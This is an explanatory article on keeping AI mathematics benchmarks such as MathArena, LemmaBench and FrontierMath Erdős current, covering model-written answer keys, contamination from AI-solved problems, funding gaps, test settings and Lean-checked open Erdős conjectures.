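At most about one key in ten was wrong in this way, and the share is lower if some of the failures were real. This upper bound doesn't cover keys with a mistake that GPT-6.1 Sol also makes. Such keys are most likely in the questions it wrote itself.

The obvious remedy is to have the strongest available model write the questions. MathArena has moved from Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-6 Astra, and then to GPT-6.1 Sol for the September and October editions of BrokenArXiv. The drawback is that the leading model is then tested on questions it wrote.

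### Source papers that used AI

The share of arXiv mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. The original MathArena pipeline discarded every paper that mentioned using AI, so by August it would have excluded a quarter of new preprints.

Filtering out papers that acknowledge AI use also penalises authors who follow good practice by disclosing it. Suppose that 40 of 100 papers used AI and 25 of them acknowledge it. Removing those 25 leaves 75 papers, of which 15 used AI, so the share falls from 40% to 20% and the pool is still far from independent of AI. Dekoninck and colleagues no longer list this filter in their description of the August pipeline. They accept that some source papers may contain AI-assisted work and do not think it affects the results much.

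Keeping the filter would also have conflicted with the new preference for resolved open questions, because AI systems now resolve many of them. Yao and colleagues collected 110 mathematical problems that remained open into 2026 and have since been solved. The published material credits an AI system with the key mathematics for 55 of these and discloses no AI use for 19. The share credited to AI rose from 14 of 34 in the first half of the year to 41 of 76 from July to September. These figures overstate AI's role in ordinary papers, because the team searched public releases of AI-produced solutions.

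OpenAI's models contributed to 46 of the 55 solutions, which makes training cutoffs a weaker safeguard against contamination. A later OpenAI model may descend from the system that found a proof, even if its training cutoff predates that proof. Yao and colleagues therefore exclude, for each model, the problems solved by its own family or before its cutoff. This leaves 15 of the 40 test problems for OpenAI's models with a June 2026 cutoff, and 30 for Anthropic's.

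AI-written sources may also speed up saturation. If a model has already found a result, its successors can probably find it too, so a benchmark drawn from such sources will favour problems that AI can already solve. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

The sources may also contain errors. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a set of results from an internal model, introduced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the release covers 372 problems, and 42% of the results come with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research mathematics, but a pipeline that processed the release on its first day could have taken an answer from one of the withdrawn proofs and might never have checked it again.

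### Who pays for the upkeep

MathArena skipped its July 2026 edition for lack of money. Writing the questions costs only about 100 dollars in model calls, and team members review them, but running the models costs far more. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate the average cost per problem at 1.07 dollars for GPT-6.1 Sol, 3.92 dollars for Claude Opus 5.5 and 11.49 dollars for Gemini 4 Argon. Running each model once on all 373 problems in the three active benchmarks therefore costs about 400, 1,500 and 4,300 dollars respectively, and the platform tests many models, often more than once. Bulgaria's education ministry partly funded the research.

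Without a July edition, every three-month window that includes July holds two editions instead of three. Scores in those windows are less precise, and a model released in the summer has fewer questions newer than its training data. LemmaBench has similar gaps. Peyronnet and colleagues could refresh it every week, but they have described only three editions, from August 2025, February 2026 and April 2026.

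The test conditions need maintenance too. In September 2025 the MathArena team let models run code up to 20 times per problem on Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, which was plenty for the models of the time. A few months later a user warned that the limit was holding some open models back, and increasing it to 200 raised DeepSeek-v3.2's score from 25% to 50%. The team also found that the phrase "think step by step" in its prompt made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early. The questions were sound in both cases, and without the user's warning and the team's investigation, the low scores would have been mistaken for weak mathematical ability.

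### Problems that nobody has solved

An unsolved problem has no answer key that could be wrong and no solution that a model could memorise, but responses are hard to grade when nobody knows the answer. Some benchmarks therefore ask only for objects that a program can check, such as a graph with certain properties. Epoch AI has a collection of 50 such problems. It estimates that 10% to 40% of them have no solution of the required kind, and in July 2026 it withdrew two because their checking programs could miss correct solutions.

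Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses Lean instead. It has 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. A model must prove the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

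Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, from 1 September. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%, and the other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost more than 220,000 dollars, including roughly 20,000 for the benchmark run.

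One of the five was probably the oldest open Erdős problem, dating from 1931. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of two work, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 for n = 4, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest number is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to about 22%, and GPT-6 Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes. The solution cost 405 dollars, so it did not count towards the score.

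By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's October release. That share includes solutions by anyone on any budget, so it isn't comparable with the 3% that GPT-6 Astra scored under the benchmark's rules.

#### What this format loses

The first loss is precision. If two equally good models solve two conjectures between them, both solutions will come from the same model about half the time, so a score of 3% against 0% is weak evidence that one model is better. The repeated attempts are stronger evidence, because GPT-6 Astra solved one of its two conjectures in six attempts out of six and the other in four out of four. The score can also jump when one proof settles several conjectures. Three of the 68 conjectures concern the number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points at distance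 1 have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, if there is a definite one, and a proof of the right value would settle all three conjectures and add 4 percentage points to a model's score.

The benchmark also depends on the taste of Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website. He picked the conjectures from 652 unsolved ones and calls the choice very personal and subjective. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, so a single new idea might settle several. The list as a whole represents Erdős's interests rather than mathematics in general.

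Without such a choice, however, the results are hard to interpret. An earlier project ran a proof-searching system on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had written in Lean. It solved nine, but some were variants or parts of problems, and it unambiguously resolved only four of the original problems. Bloom adds that many Erdős problems were obscure and were solved with small changes to known methods. Yao and colleagues' larger collection contains 12,151 problem records, but 46% of them have no confirmed status, so a pipeline that drew on it could easily pose a question that someone answered years ago.

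A Lean benchmark measures translation into Lean as well as mathematics, and scores can rise just because Lean's library grows. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to formalize a deep known result from scratch. The statements need checking too. AI wrote 18 of the 68 statements, and Bloom checked each of these against the original problem. When a model proves a supposedly open statement, Yao and colleagues think an error in the statement is more likely than a real solution, so they review the statement before announcing anything.

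Finally, each conjecture is usable only until someone solves it, because the proof may then enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI plans to remove the conjectures solved before a new model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest. But nobody had solved the remaining conjectures by that cutoff, so every earlier model scores zero on them. The comparison would lose GPT-6 Astra's two successes, and with them the evidence that it was better than the other four. Yao and colleagues' rule also excludes problems that a model's own family solved later. Epoch AI's rule doesn't, which matters because an OpenAI system solved many of the 17.

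Experts have to select new conjectures to replace those that have been used up. Bloom chose the 68 open problems on his website that he considered most interesting and difficult, about a tenth of the total, so a second list would have to come from the problems he left out.
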